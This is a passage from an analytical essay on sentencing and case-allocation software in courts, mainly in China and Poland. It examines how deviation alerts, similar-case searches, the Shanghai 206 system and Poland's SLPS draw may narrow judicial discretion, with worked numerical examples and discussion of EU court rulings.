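Either approach requires the judge to know where the 10 points came from. Stevenson and Slobogin suggest telling judges the three facts that contributed most to each defendant's score. They argue that a published list of factors is not enough, because a judge who sees age among a dozen others will not realise how much it matters. For a short worksheet like Daniel's, the court could show the points for every fact, so the judge would see that six of the ten came from his age and only one from his criminal record. Virginia's judges were more lenient to young defendants than to older ones with the same score, so some may already make this kind of adjustment. But without seeing the points, they have to guess how large it should be.

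## Pressure towards uniform sentences

A judge who can see that most of Daniel's points come from his age can treat him differently from a 40-year-old with the same score. Other software makes it harder to treat offenders differently, because it compares a draft sentence with earlier ones and issues a deviation alert if the draft differs too much. It doesn't have to predict whether anyone will reoffend. Courts use it to make sentences more consistent, but it can also make them more uniform.

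Consistency means treating like cases alike, while uniformity means treating different cases alike. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge sentence shoplifters who all stole goods of the same value. Some took food because they had no money, and others took goods to sell. The table gives the sentences in months.

| | Stole from need, lenient judge | Stole from need, strict judge | Stole to sell, lenient judge | Stole to sell, strict judge |
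|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Consistent sentences | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Uniform sentences | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The average sentence is 10 months in every row. Both changes remove the four-month gap between the judges, but uniform sentences also remove the eight-month gap between people who stole from need and people who stole for profit. The two changes would look equally successful in a study of variation between judges, and uniform sentences would look better in a study of the overall spread of sentences, because they have no spread.

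### The argument for standardising sentences

The case for deviation alerts has three steps:

1. Like cases deserve like sentences.
2. Software can identify which cases are alike.
3. A sentence that departs from those in like cases is therefore probably a mistake.

Chinese courts have developed software based on this argument. In its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, which also sets policy for lower courts, told courts to develop systems that send judges similar cases, so that rulings become more uniform, and systems that warn of deviations. It listed these warnings among management tools, along with the prevention of judicial corruption. This strengthens the argument, since an unusually light sentence might be a sign that someone has bribed the judge.

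The law usually gives judges a range of sentences because reasonable people disagree about how much punishment a crime deserves. Two offenders in the same position may have a right to sentences from the same range, but not necessarily to the same number of months. Earlier sentences may also have been unjust, and Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* warns that a system trained on past cases can entrench the injustices in them.

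The second step is the weakest in practice. China's People's Court Case Database opened in February 2024 to help judges avoid different rulings in similar cases, according to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Launches Database to Help Judges Make More Uniform Decisions* (2024). Ten months later it held 4,338 edited cases covering every area of law. Finder (2024), in *Update on the People’s Court Case Database*, asked a small, unscientific sample of experienced judges in major cities what they thought of it. Several said it had too few cases in any one area for a proper comparison, and one said the summaries left out too many facts.

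A bigger database of the same kind would not necessarily help with sentencing. The rules that Wininger (2024) translates in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures* generally allow at most two "reference cases" on the same legal issue. Two cases can show how to interpret a law but are too few to show the normal range of sentences for a theft.

Other Chinese systems draw on far more data. Shanghai's "206" system, which prosecutors and judges use in criminal cases, considers more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven them. But even with more variables, which cases are alike depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two thieves with different jobs may pose different risks of reoffending but deserve the same blame, so somebody has to decide whether employment should count. In China, internal court authorities often define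 what counts as similar, as Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*.

The system can also miss the fact that matters most. In Harris County's bail records, two family assaults of very different severity appeared under the same class of charge. In the shoplifting example, software that recorded the value of the goods but not the motive would treat all four cases alike. It might warn the judges about their 6-month and 14-month sentences even after the judges had become consistent.

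Even if the software finds the right cases, an unusual sentence may be correct. The judge may know something that the records leave out, or may have noticed that the earlier sentences were wrong. Overriding a tool is not a reliable sign of poor judgment, at least in bail decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judges who did better than the tool overrode it about as often as those who did worse.

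Despite these objections, it makes sense to ask judges to recheck unusual sentences if those contain more mistakes than ordinary ones. An alert could catch a judge who had misread the statutory maximum or typed 24 months instead of 14. That would justify a private reminder, which the judge could dismiss after checking. Making the judge defend the sentence to a superior needs a stronger justification, because the judge may then change a correct sentence to avoid having to defend it.

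### How alerts could keep narrowing the range

Alerts could also become stricter over time without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a court has ten recent sentences for similar thefts, of 6, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 18 months. Their average is 12 months and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 3.2. The software issues an alert for any sentence more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average:

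Permitted range without an alert = average ± 1.5 × standard deviation

This range runs from about 7.3 to 16.7 months, so the sentences of 6 and 18 months would trigger alerts. Suppose that ten similar offenders come to court the next year, and the judges give the same sentences, except that they replace 6 months with 8 and 18 months with 16 to avoid alerts. The average is still 12, but the standard deviation falls to about 2.4. If the software uses only the new sentences, the range shrinks to 8.3–15.7 months, and the sentences of 8 and 16 months, which would not have triggered alerts a year earlier, now do.

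This invented example shows why past sentences are a poor standard once the software has begun to influence them, though a court could prevent the problem by fixing the range or leaving out sentences that judges had changed after an alert. Under China's 2020 rules on similar-case searches, judges should focus on the last three years for most types of case. If alerts used the same period, the more varied sentences from before the software arrived would soon drop out of the comparison.

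Chinese officials have a further reason to see variation as error. The dissertation *Smart courts, smart justice?* argues that the reforms rest on a belief that automation will make the administration of justice a real science, and therefore fairer. If every case has a scientifically correct answer, then when two judges would sentence the same case differently, at least one must be wrong. This is a form of the formalism that Pruss finds in American sentencing tools, though in China it is closer to official policy.

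### From draft to judgment in a Chinese court

In July 2020, the Supreme People's Court made similar-case searches compulsory for certain cases. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) lists the main situations in which a judge had to search: when the relevant legal principles were unclear or conflicting, when the case was going to a meeting of senior colleagues for discussion, and when a court president or division head asked for a search. China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System* reports that measures issued in November 2021 extended the requirement to more cases.

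The rules for the new case database went further in May 2024. In Wininger's translation, courts at all levels "shall search" the database when hearing a case and decide with reference to the similar cases they find. Finder seems to read the duty more narrowly, as applying when a judge is already carrying out a similar-case search. The rules also include database use in courts' evaluations of the quality of judges' work, so judges have a personal reason to comply.

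Practice differs between courts, and not every court has all the software. Where a court uses the full set of controls, a case with an unusual sentence goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Search.** The judge looks for similar cases, starting with the "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court has selected as models, then its other cases and rulings, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of other higher courts and the judge's own court. A match at one level ends the search.
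2. **Record.** The judge describes the search in a report for the case file, including the database used and what the judge did with the results.
3. **Draft.** The judge writes a judgment, sometimes starting from one that software has generated.
4. **Alert.** The software compares the draft with earlier rulings or internal guidelines and warns of any deviation. Some platforms also propose a correction.
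5. **Justification.** The judge changes the draft or explains the departure to the court's leaders.
6. **Review.** Leaders who disagree can ask the judge to reconsider, or send the case to a meeting of professional judges or to the adjudication committee, a senior decision-making body within the court.
7. **Judgment.** The judge or panel issues the decision.

The cases a judge finds differ in authority. A judge should follow a relevant guiding case unless newer law conflicts with it, but only has to consider the others. Under the 2024 rules, a judge may borrow the reasoning of a case in the database but may not cite it as the legal basis for the decision. If a prosecutor or defence lawyer relies on such a case, the court must respond to it in the judgment. In practice, many Chinese courts have ignored citations even of guiding cases, so judges follow earlier decisions less closely than the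 written rules require.

The judge may record the search in the trial report, but neither the parties nor their lawyers can read it. If a judge shortened or lengthened a draft sentence after an alert, neither the prosecution nor the defendant would know that the judge had first thought a different sentence was right.

### What court leaders can do about a departure

The duty to justify a departure matters more in China than it would in a court where judges work independently of their superiors. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes how draft judgments used to have no effect until court leaders reviewed and signed them. Reforms that began in 2014 took away this power and gave judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their decisions. Research that Papagianneas cites found that judges became substantially more autonomous and better able to resist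 interference.

However, court leaders kept a duty to supervise four types of sensitive case: group disputes that could affect social stability, difficult cases with a major impact on society, cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one, and cases in which someone has accused the judge of misconduct. A possible conflict with an earlier decision is therefore enough to bring a case to a leader's attention, even if the case has no political significance.

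National guidance from November 2021 allows leaders in such cases to ask for progress reports, read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to reconsider the judgment, or refer the case to colleagues or a higher court. Under the guidance, leaders who use these powers properly are not interfering. They may choose which measures to use, and may also supervise other cases where they consider it necessary.

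Papagianneas studied two platforms that automate this supervision, using reports that officials had published as models for other courts. The high court of Jiangxi province built one partly because its leaders thought rulings in similar cases were too inconsistent. Its software scans each new case, compares it with others in the database and sends any case of the four sensitive types to a court leader. The leader must choose a response on the platform, which records the choice. Higher courts can use the data to evaluate both judges and leaders.

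The second platform, in the city of Yibin, works in a similar way and also records when a leader fails to respond to a warning. Yibin's rules forbid leaders to change a ruling directly or give spoken instructions, but allow a leader to replace the judge in one of these cases "when necessary". A judge who knows this might reasonably treat a request to reconsider as more than advice.

These platforms also constrain court leaders, which may help judges. A leader who wanted a particular result for improper reasons would once have spoken privately to the judge. If all supervision has to go through the platform, the leader leaves a record that could end their career. Papagianneas reports that some leaders avoided recording their interventions even after the rules required it, which suggests that they found the requirement uncomfortable. Judges may therefore still face informal pressure in a court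 whose digital record shows none.

The right baseline is hard to choose. A judge who must explain an unusual sentence to a superior has less practical freedom than one who can issue it without explanation. But before the reforms, a Chinese judge needed a superior's signature even for usual sentences. Deviation alerts may have removed some of the freedom judges had gained since 2014 while still leaving them with more than they had before the reforms. Papagianneas also notes that most cases are routine and that a single judge usually decides them with no further review.

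### Signs that judges feel the pressure

Luo used fieldwork and court documents to study how judges experience the software. A provincial high court told Luo, "We are moving from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person." In one court in Jiangsu province, where software drafts whole judgments from templates, judges called the result "multiple-choice justice" because they had little room to add their own views before the judgment became final.

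Luo argues that the duty to justify a departure from the system's recommendation creates a presumption against independent reasoning. On this account, judges start with the recommended outcome and then look for earlier cases that support it, when they should start with the facts and the law. This would narrow both the sentence and the reasons behind it, and it would be hard to detect because the judgment would cite proper legal grounds either way.

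The incentives make Luo's account plausible. A judge who follows similar cases can point to them if anyone later questions the decision, while one who departs from them has to defend a personal view and remains responsible for the decision for life. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of bail, a judge who defies a recommendation faces an extra penalty only if the decision turns out badly. A Chinese judge who receives an alert has to spend time on an explanation even if the sentence is right, so the alert can discourage even judges who are completely sure of themselves from departing from similar cases.

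Still, these accounts do not show how often judges give in. A judge who complains about multiple-choice justice may be describing a few bad experiences, and others may write a one-line explanation and carry on. Papagianneas says it is unknown how the platforms affect judges' behaviour and whether judges have found ways round them. The official reports give reasons to expect some resistance. For example, some local courts in Jiangxi made little use of the platform.

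One detail in the Jiangxi report does suggest deference. When a higher court overturned a ruling, the platform prompted the original judge to agree or object, which gave lower-court judges a new way to disagree. But the court hierarchy discouraged them from using it. They were reluctant to object, and higher-court judges disliked it when they did.

Similar-case searches may also have benefits. The Supreme People's Court Monitor points out that Chinese judges were already using earlier cases to fill gaps in the law before the 2020 guidance, and that the guidance could make litigation more predictable. A judge who finds a well-reasoned precedent can learn from it, and may even be able to use it to defend an unusual decision to a sceptical superior. But a later discussion there argues that the searches are probably meant mainly for administrative consistency within the court system. If so, judges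 have less reason to expect a good precedent to protect them when it conflicts with their own court's usual practice.

### The official position that AI only assists

China's official policy, set out in the 2022 opinions, is that AI may not replace the judge however far the technology advances, that its results are only for reference, and that the human decision-maker is responsible. Every user also has the right to decline AI assistance or stop using it. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), Supreme People's Court president Zhang Jun repeated in a March 2026 report to the national legislature that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

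Judges could still face pressure towards uniform sentences under this policy, even though it rules out a binding formula. A judge can decline an AI search tool because the 2020 guidance allows keyword searches for similar cases. It is less clear how a judge could decline a deviation alert. The 2022 opinions treat these alerts as a tool for managing courts, so the "user" with a right to switch one off may be the court leader who receives it rather than the judge whose draft triggered it.

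Other official statements suggest that the software is hard to avoid. The Supreme People's Court says AI has a role in every verdict, Chen reports in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*. That role could be as small as transcribing a hearing or as large as recommending a sentence, so the claim is little evidence of AI's influence. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) found no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, so the right to decline it rests on judicial policy that the Supreme People's Court can revise.

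### Shanghai's 206 system and the role of prosecutors

Chinese courts have experimented with sentencing software since 2006, when a district court in the city of Zibo introduced a program it had developed with a technology company. The Shanghai High People's Court and the AI company iFlytek developed a broader tool, the 206 system, which covers the criminal process from pretrial detention to sentencing. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and the software finds similar cases and recommends a sentence based on patterns in past verdicts.

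Wu and Lin studied the system using data from Shanghai's prosecution service. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those they made without it. Cases with AI assistance also took 23% less time.

The difference of 10.2 percentage points is the effect of the software only if the two groups of cases were otherwise similar. Prosecutors might have used the software more often for simple thefts, where the sentence is easy to predict, than for complicated frauds. Judges would then have accepted more of the AI-supported recommendations even if the software had contributed nothing. More experienced prosecutors might also have been quicker, or slower, to adopt it. A randomised trial like Dane County's would remove these doubts.

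Even a fair comparison of acceptance rates would not show that the software had influenced judges. Suppose a judge thinks a thief should get 14 months. A prosecutor working without the software recommends 20, and the judge rejects this and imposes 14. With the software, which has learned from past verdicts what judges tend to do, the prosecutor recommends 14 and the judge accepts. The acceptance rate has gone up, but the sentence is the same and the judge has lost no discretion.

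The software might instead lead the prosecutor to recommend 18 months, and the judge might accept because the figure seems to reflect thousands of earlier cases. The offender would then serve four extra months because the judge deferred. The acceptance rate would rise by the same amount in both cases, so the Shanghai figures are consistent with either.

If the second story is common, discretion has moved from judges to prosecutors, much as it did under the binding US guidelines. The prosecutor chooses the figure, and the judge increasingly approves it. But prosecutors may not gain much freedom. In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin found a typical anchoring effect: prosecutors who saw the AI's figure first found it very hard to move away from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. Those who chose the variables and the past cases may then have the most influence over the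 result.

The software can also affect a sentence before a judge sees the case. In China, 87% of criminal cases now go through a procedure in which defendants who admit guilt can receive a lighter sentence. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor might show a defendant a prediction of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. The defendant must decide whether the prediction is realistic, usually with no way to check it. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know a prosecutor has used it.

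This secrecy makes the second step of the argument for standardising even harder to defend. The defence lawyer has the strongest reason to explain why a case is unlike earlier ones, but cannot see which cases the software selected. A lawyer who could see them might notice that the other thieves had all planned their crimes, or that none had repaid the victim. Judges would then have a reason, which neither the software nor the prosecutor had given them, to depart from the usual sentence.

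Wu and Lin suggest giving the defence access and requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. The second proposal would reduce anchoring, and it could also produce the evidence missing from the acceptance rates. If judges recorded their intended sentence before seeing the software's figure, researchers could see how often they changed it, by how much and in which direction.

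### Whether sentences have become more alike

Wu and Lin say that the 206 system appears to make sentencing more consistent. The acceptance rates do not measure this, because a judge can agree with every prosecutor while sentences for similar crimes still vary between prosecutors. The anchoring they observed would probably bring prosecutors' recommendations closer together, but that could make sentences either more consistent or merely more uniform.

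Measuring the change would take two comparisons. The first would test whether sentences for similar offenders became more alike after courts adopted the software, correcting for chance and for changes in the mix of cases. The second would test whether relevant facts, such as the motive for a theft, still affected sentences as much as before. If variation between judges fell and the effect of motive stayed the same, the software would have made sentencing more consistent. If both fell, some of that consistency would have come from ignoring differences between offenders. The second comparison is much harder because the facts most likely to lose influence are those never recorded in the database.

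Figures from the southern city of Shenzhen are about speed. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* describes a system that the city's Intermediate People's Court built in 2024 around large language models adapted to law. It covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, including preparing documents. The court says its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens more cities will introduce the system.

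On these figures, a judge working 250 days a year would have gone from about two cases a day to about three. If judges' hours stayed the same, the time available for each case fell by a third. That time pressure could discourage departures even if the system never issued an alert. The figures do not show whether sentences in Shenzhen became more alike, and the software may not have caused the whole increase in cases.

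That could be harmless if the software saved the time on transcripts and forms, and judges might even have more time to think about each sentence. The risk comes when software also writes the judgment, as it does in some of the courts Luo describes. Suppose a judge can approve a standard draft in ten minutes but needs an hour to write an unusual one. The extra 50 minutes may not matter on a quiet day, but when two more cases are waiting, the judge has a reason to accept the standard sentence for a shoplifter who stole from need, although no rule requires it and no superior has asked for it.

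## Tools that allocate cases to judges

Shenzhen's system helps judges with cases they already have, while allocation software determines which judge gets a case. The software doesn't advise that judge on the decision, but it can change the result because judges in the same court may decide similar cases very differently, as Harris County's bail magistrates did.

### Whose discretion is at stake

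When a court assigns cases by hand, a court president or head of division usually picks the judge. A president who knows the bench well can influence the result without speaking to anyone, by choosing a judge who is likely to decide the case a certain way. Allocation tools mainly reduce this discretion over who hears a case. The judge who receives the case can still choose any lawful outcome.

Random allocation may even give judges more freedom, because managers can use case assignments to put pressure on them. In October 2021, the college of the regional court in Słupsk, Poland, a management body within the court, took about 70 pending cases away from one of its judges. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Niezawisłość sędziowska* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, explains that such a decision needs objective and precise criteria and a statement of reasons, since it could otherwise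 be a disguised punishment. A judge who expects to lose cases after an unwelcome ruling has less freedom in practice than in law. Random allocation protects that judge, provided nobody can reassign the cases afterwards.

### Draws, matching and sorting

The simplest tool is a random draw, which involves no prediction about the case. A pure draw can leave judges with uneven caseloads in the short run. If a court randomly assigns 100 cases among ten judges, each gets ten on average, but the judge with the most will typically get about 15 and the judge with the fewest about five. Courts therefore often weight the draw by workload. *Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo, 2025) gives the example of a system that picks at random among the judges with the fewest open cases.

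Weighting makes the draw fairer to judges but easier to predict. If only one judge has the lightest workload, the next case is certain to go to that judge, and a lawyer who knows this can time a filing to get or avoid that judge.

Machine-learning software uses facts about the case and the judges to match each case with a suitable judge. It learns from past cases which judges handled which kinds of case well. Zuo reports that only Chinese courts use such software.

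Predictive sorting puts a case on a procedural track, such as a short written procedure or a full hearing, based on a software prediction of what the case will involve. The choice of track affects how much attention the case gets, even if the same judge would hear it either way.

### Two judges and one sorting rule

Suppose a court has two bail judges. Over a run of similar defendants, one releases 40% and the other releases 80%. A defendant's chance of release before the court assigns a judge is:

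Chance of release = (chance of the stricter judge × 40%) + (chance of the more lenient judge × 80%)

With an even draw, every defendant has a 60% chance. If the more lenient judge works part-time and hears only a quarter of the cases, that chance falls to 50% for everyone. A weighted draw can therefore make a court harsher, but it does so equally for all defendants.

Suppose a risk assessment tool labels 100 defendants high-risk and 100 low-risk, and the court uses the label to choose the judge. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each judge ignores risk and would release the same share of either group.

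| Allocation rule | High-risk released | Low-risk released | Total released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even random draw | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 |
| High-risk cases to the stricter judge | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 120 |
| High-risk cases to the more lenient judge | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 |

Under the second rule, high-risk defendants are half as likely to be released as low-risk ones, yet neither judge has changed how they decide. Each judge, and the court as a whole, still releases the same share of defendants as before. Two nearly identical defendants on either side of the tool's cut-off now have 80% and 40% chances of release.

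Neither judge has decided that these high-risk defendants should have a lower chance of release, although some people would welcome this result because many courts want to detain more of them. A judge can override a recommendation to detain, but may not know that a case was assigned to them because of a risk score. The defendant also could not easily win an appeal by pointing to the other judge's habits, because both judges' decisions are lawful.

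Sorting also distorts comparisons between judges, which rely on random assignment. Suppose, more realistically, that both judges respond to risk. The stricter one releases 30% of high-risk defendants and 50% of low-risk ones, and the more lenient one releases 70% and 90%. If each hears an equal mix of high-risk and low-risk cases, their overall release rates are again 40% and 80%. If the stricter judge hears only high-risk cases and the other only low-risk ones, the rates become 30% and 90%. The gap grows from 40 points to 60 though neither judge has changed, and a researcher unaware of the sorting would conclude that the difference in their strictness had grown.

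### How Chinese courts replaced manual assignment

The best data on a real change in how courts allocate cases come from China, where division heads or court staff used to choose the judge for each case. They could consider a judge's experience and skills, but personal connections could also affect the choice. From 2014, the Supreme People's Court encouraged courts to automate assignment, partly to stop people from steering cases to favoured judges.

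Zuo dated the change in 26 provinces, mostly from the contracts their high courts signed with software companies. Eight provinces chose random assignment and 18 chose machine learning, each using one system for all its courts. Zuo extracted details of the judges, cases and written judgments from 66 million published case documents. The study compares changes in court divisions that had switched with changes over the same period in divisions that switched later to the same kind of system. Stevenson and Doleac made a similar comparison between eligible and ineligible defendants in Virginia.

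The two groups of divisions had followed similar trends before the switch, which gives some support to comparing them. But Chinese courts were undergoing other reforms in the same years, including the one that ended leaders' power to sign off draft judgments. If a province introduced other reforms at the same time as the software, the software's estimated effect would include theirs. Zuo describes the paper as preliminary and had not finished checking whether the provinces' characteristics predicted when they switched.

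To see which judges got complex cases, Zuo built an index of complexity from facts known before assignment, such as the number of parties, the money in dispute and the number of legal claims. Under manual assignment, more experienced judges got slightly more complex cases. Random assignment removed this link. Assignment by machine learning weakened the link but did not remove it, and made female judges more likely to receive complex cases.

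All these links were weak. Even before the change, a judge one standard deviation above average on a characteristic such as experience got cases less than a tenth of a standard deviation more complex. Criminal divisions showed no significant link to begin with, and their allocation patterns hardly changed under either system. The study therefore provides little evidence that allocation software changed which judges heard the harder criminal cases.

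After courts adopted random assignment, judges with better past performance still tended to get simpler cases, which should not happen if assignment is truly random. Zuo's calculation pools judges from different courts, so the pattern may arise only because courts with harder cases have more appeals, which lower their judges' measured performance. It is also possible that someone was still influencing the assignments.

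Zuo measured a court's output by how many cases it processed, how often parties appealed its rulings, and how often higher courts reversed them. Zuo measured judges' effort by the length of their judgments and the number of legal provisions they cited. The table gives the changes in standard deviations.

| | Random assignment | Machine-learning assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Link between experience and complexity | Disappeared | Weakened |
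| Court performance | −0.054 | +0.025 (not significant) |
| Judicial effort | −0.114 | −0.010 (not significant) |

Performance fell under random assignment by enough to move a court division from about the 50th percentile to the 48th. The fall came mainly from appeals, which rose by around six per division each quarter. Judgments became about 47 Chinese characters shorter, and judges cited roughly one fewer legal provision for every ten cases.

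These figures are weak evidence that random assignment made judges' work worse. Zuo notes that people may have appealed more because they had less confidence in the new judge, or because they had come to see higher courts as less corrupt. A shorter judgment may be just as well reasoned. Effort fell immediately after the switch and then returned to about its old level, which suggests that judges were getting used to unfamiliar cases. When Zuo looked at five types of division separately, none showed a significant fall in effort.

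Provinces chose their systems partly according to which software company was nearby, and those that chose random draws had heavier caseloads and fewer judges, so Zuo compared each group only with itself. The table therefore does not show that machine learning performed better than the other systems.

Zuo thinks the machine-learning software probably reproduces the old pattern of assignments because it learned from them. If so, division heads can no longer pick the judge for a particular case, but their past habits still influence who gets it. Some of those habits were sensible, such as giving hard cases to experienced judges. Others may have been favouritism, and the software could have learned those too if they left a pattern in its data.

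However, Zuo did not measure favouritism or whether the parties' chances of winning changed, and the study has no figures on sentences. It is therefore unclear whether either system achieved the reform's main purpose of stopping people from choosing their judge.

### Poland's dispute over who controls the draw

Poland's ordinary courts have used software known by its Polish initials, SLPS, to assign cases to judges since 2018. CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question*, an article from a civil society project on digital policy, describes the system as powered by AI. But the Court of Justice of the EU's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025), the official notice of a case about the system, calls it a random number generator. Unlike the machine-learning systems in China, SLPS is not designed to match cases with suitable judges.

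The argument for SLPS, Poland's case-allocation software, is that a court president cannot give a case to a friendly judge if a computer makes the choice. The main objection is that the justice ministry developed the software and the minister wrote the rules it follows. In 2021, after a transparency foundation went to court, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court held that the algorithm was public information. But the source code remains secret, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, so neither the parties nor the judge can check that the program follows its published description.

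Judges nicknamed the system "ziobrolotek", combining the name of Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister who introduced it, with that of a lottery. In 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025), a later justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, explains the nickname by saying that one person in the ministry could determine who got which case. He attributes this claim to IT specialists but does not identify a case in which anyone did this.

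Statistics would probably not reveal whether someone had rigged the allocation of cases. Suppose a court has ten judges and someone at the ministry rigs the draw in one politically important case. The chosen judge already had a 10% chance of getting it, so the result looks ordinary. If the same judge received eight of ten such cases, chance would be a very poor explanation, but a careful manipulator would not need to interfere so often.

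Publishing the code would help, but people would also need to know that the court was running the published version. To show this, the court could fix a secret starting number for the random number generator before the draw and reveal it afterward. Anyone could then rerun the program and check that it produced the same judge. Knowing the code would not help anyone predict the result before the number was revealed.

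In October 2025, Żurek announced a different solution for cases heard by three judges. SLPS would still draw the rapporteur, the judge who leads the case. The head of the department in each court would select the other two judges, following what Żurek called a clear procedure.

Critics see this as a way for the government to control the courts. Alapjogokért Központ's *Suwerenność narodu vs. liberalna jurystokracja* (2025), a polemical report from a conservative Hungarian think tank, accuses Poland's authorities since 2023 of abolishing random allocation and manipulating panels in criminal cases. "Abolishing" overstates Żurek's plan, since the draw still determines the rapporteur. The worry about panels is more serious, because the other two judges can outvote the rapporteur.

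Suppose half the judges in a department are strict and half are lenient. If the software draws all three members of the panel, a lenient majority is about as likely as a strict one. But if the software draws only the rapporteur and the department head freely chooses the other two, the head can produce either majority, whichever rapporteur is drawn. The rapporteur usually knows the file better than the other two and may have more influence, but cannot win a vote alone.

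How much discretion remains depends on how those two judges are chosen. If the department head merely applies a fixed rota, there is hardly any room for manipulation, though lawyers might be able to predict the choice. If the head can pick whoever seems suitable, Poland has restored much of the discretion that random allocation was supposed to remove.

Żurek's supporters could reply that it is safer to trust someone inside each court than someone in the ministry. A dishonest department head can affect only one department, while anyone who controlled SLPS could interfere across the country. This is a good argument if the ministry could manipulate the draw. If it couldn't, the reform gave department heads new power and removed none from the ministry. Because the code is secret, it is difficult for either side to prove its case.

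### What the EU's top court decided in *Rowicz*

The *Rowicz* case began with two appeals about late commercial payments, but the questions it raised also apply to criminal courts. The college of the Warsaw regional court had released a judge from the cases, and SLPS drew a replacement. In February 2025, the regional court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether a court formed this way was an independent and impartial tribunal "previously established by law", as EU law requires.

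The Warsaw court objected that the college had released the first judge without legal grounds, that a government minister controlled the software and its rules, and that nobody outside could check how the software worked. It also complained that SLPS spread work unevenly. According to CADE, the court argued that some judges could have too many cases and others too few, which could delay some parties' cases. Finally, the court objected that the judges concerned could not challenge allocation decisions in court.

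EU Law Radar, which follows cases before the EU court, argues that a random draw can disguise an improper removal. Suppose the court's president can remove the more lenient of the two bail judges whenever the draw selects that judge. The stricter judge will then get every case, although the software worked correctly each time and the president never named a replacement. The power that some Chinese court leaders have to replace a judge "when necessary" creates the same weakness.

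In March 2026, Advocate General Spielmann, who advises the EU court, proposed that national law should not let a court's college take cases from a judge, even if the judge agrees, unless the law sets out criteria and requires reasons. He would accept a random draw if it had safeguards against arbitrary use and undue interference. The judge would not need a personal right to challenge the allocation as long as a court could review it during the case.

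On 15 October 2026, the court held that the newly drawn panel was an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026). It found the panel lawful even though the first judge, who had asked to be released, could not challenge the reassignment. The court also said that SLPS should operate under transparent rules that rule out arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

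The judgment supports random allocation only to a limited extent. It concerns a judge who wanted to give up the cases, so it does not approve removals against a judge's will. The earlier Słupsk judgment requires criteria and reasons when a college releases a judge. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Wyrok Trybunału (czwarta izba) z dnia 14 listopada 2024 r* (2025) summarises a November 2024 judgment on a Polish rule that stopped parties from relying on breaches of the allocation rules in an appeal. The court ruled against a complete ban on such review.

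The three judgments limit the people who administer the draw more firmly than the software that performs it. This makes sense if the greatest danger is that a manager will remove an inconvenient judge before the draw, but it is less reassuring if the danger is in the program. Even if a ministry published every rule for the draw, the parties might still be unable to check whether the software had followed them.

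### Sorting cases before a judge reads them

Some courts use software to sort cases by subject before a judge considers them. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court developed VICTOR with the University of Brasília to identify incoming appeals that raise legal issues the court has already grouped into numbered themes. The court can return an appeal to a lower court if it belongs to one of these themes, so the label can determine whether a justice examines it. In Colombia, PretorIA helps the Constitutional Court search and classify rulings on "tutelas", which are urgent complaints about fundamental rights. The court receives far more of these rulings than it could review in full, and selects only a small share.

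VICTOR's task is closer to recognising that an appeal about pensions belongs with other pension appeals. Neither system needs to predict whether a person will commit a crime or how a judge will vote. A correct label takes little discretion from anyone, but if the label is wrong, the appeal may go back to the lower court before a justice has seen what is unusual about it, leaving the justice no chance to use discretion.

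A sorting tool can cause problems even if a judge reads every file and may move a case to a different track. Suppose a court receives 1,000 appeals, of which 100 raise a new legal issue. The tool sends 90 of those 100 to the slow track for a full hearing, along with 40 routine appeals. The other 870, including ten that raise a new issue, go to the fast track.

The tool has caught 90% of the unusual appeals, so a judge on the fast track now finds only one in every 87 files. After weeks of routine appeals, the judge has little reason to look hard for the next exception, because the label "routine" has nearly always been right. The missed appeals are also likely to be those whose new issue is hardest to spot, since the tool has already removed the obvious ones.

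The problem would not show up in the court's records if the judge missed the same issues as the tool. A court could test for it by randomly sending a small share of fast-track appeals to a full hearing. If the results were much the same as they would have been on paper, the sorting would be saving time with little harm. If full hearings often produced a different result, the fast track would be narrowing what judges consider, even though every judge on it could ask for a hearing.

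## Who answers for a decision a tool has shaped

When software wrongly puts an appeal on the fast track, the judge who decides it can explain the ruling, but not why the appeal never got a full hearing. A risk score can cause a similar problem at sentencing. Most judges could explain why a long criminal record calls for prison, but not why a tool gave the defendant 8 out of 10 instead of 6. If the two extra points lengthened the sentence and nobody else has to explain them either, there is an accountability gap, because nobody has to answer for the extra time.

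### The argument for a gap, and the replies

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone must be able to answer for every part of a criminal sentence.
2. A judge can answer only for reasons that the judge understands and adopts.
3. A risk tool contains choices that people outside the case made, such as which outcome to predict, how many points each fact adds and where the cut-offs fall.
4. Judges often neither understand nor adopt those choices.

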